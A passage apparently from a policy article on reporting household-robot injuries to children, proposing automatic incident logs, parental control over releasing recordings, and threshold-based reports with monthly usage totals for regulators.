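| Outcome | Scald on the forearm; afraid of the robot a month later | Physical and psychological harm |
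| Hours of use | 60 on this version, 5 with a child nearby | How often such injuries happen |

Both the family and the robot should record who was present during an incident. If the robot's cameras missed a toddler, its log will omit the child too, and that failure to detect the child may have caused the accident.

The robot should save the record automatically after a hard contact, before a reset or the next update can erase it. As with any other clip from the home, a parent should decide whether to release the recording, unless a court orders its release. The parents should also get a copy. Stewart expects makers to argue that the family misused the robot or failed to supervise it, and parents would struggle to respond if only the maker had the evidence.

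Makers could submit a full record only when someone needed medical treatment or the robot exceeded a force limit on a person, because full records of every bump would overwhelm investigators with trivial cases. For everything else, they could send monthly totals for each software version. Those totals should include the hours with a child nearby and the number of times the safety filter activated. They would take little effort to collect, and regulators could use them to replace the guessed hours in the Chinese example with measured ones.
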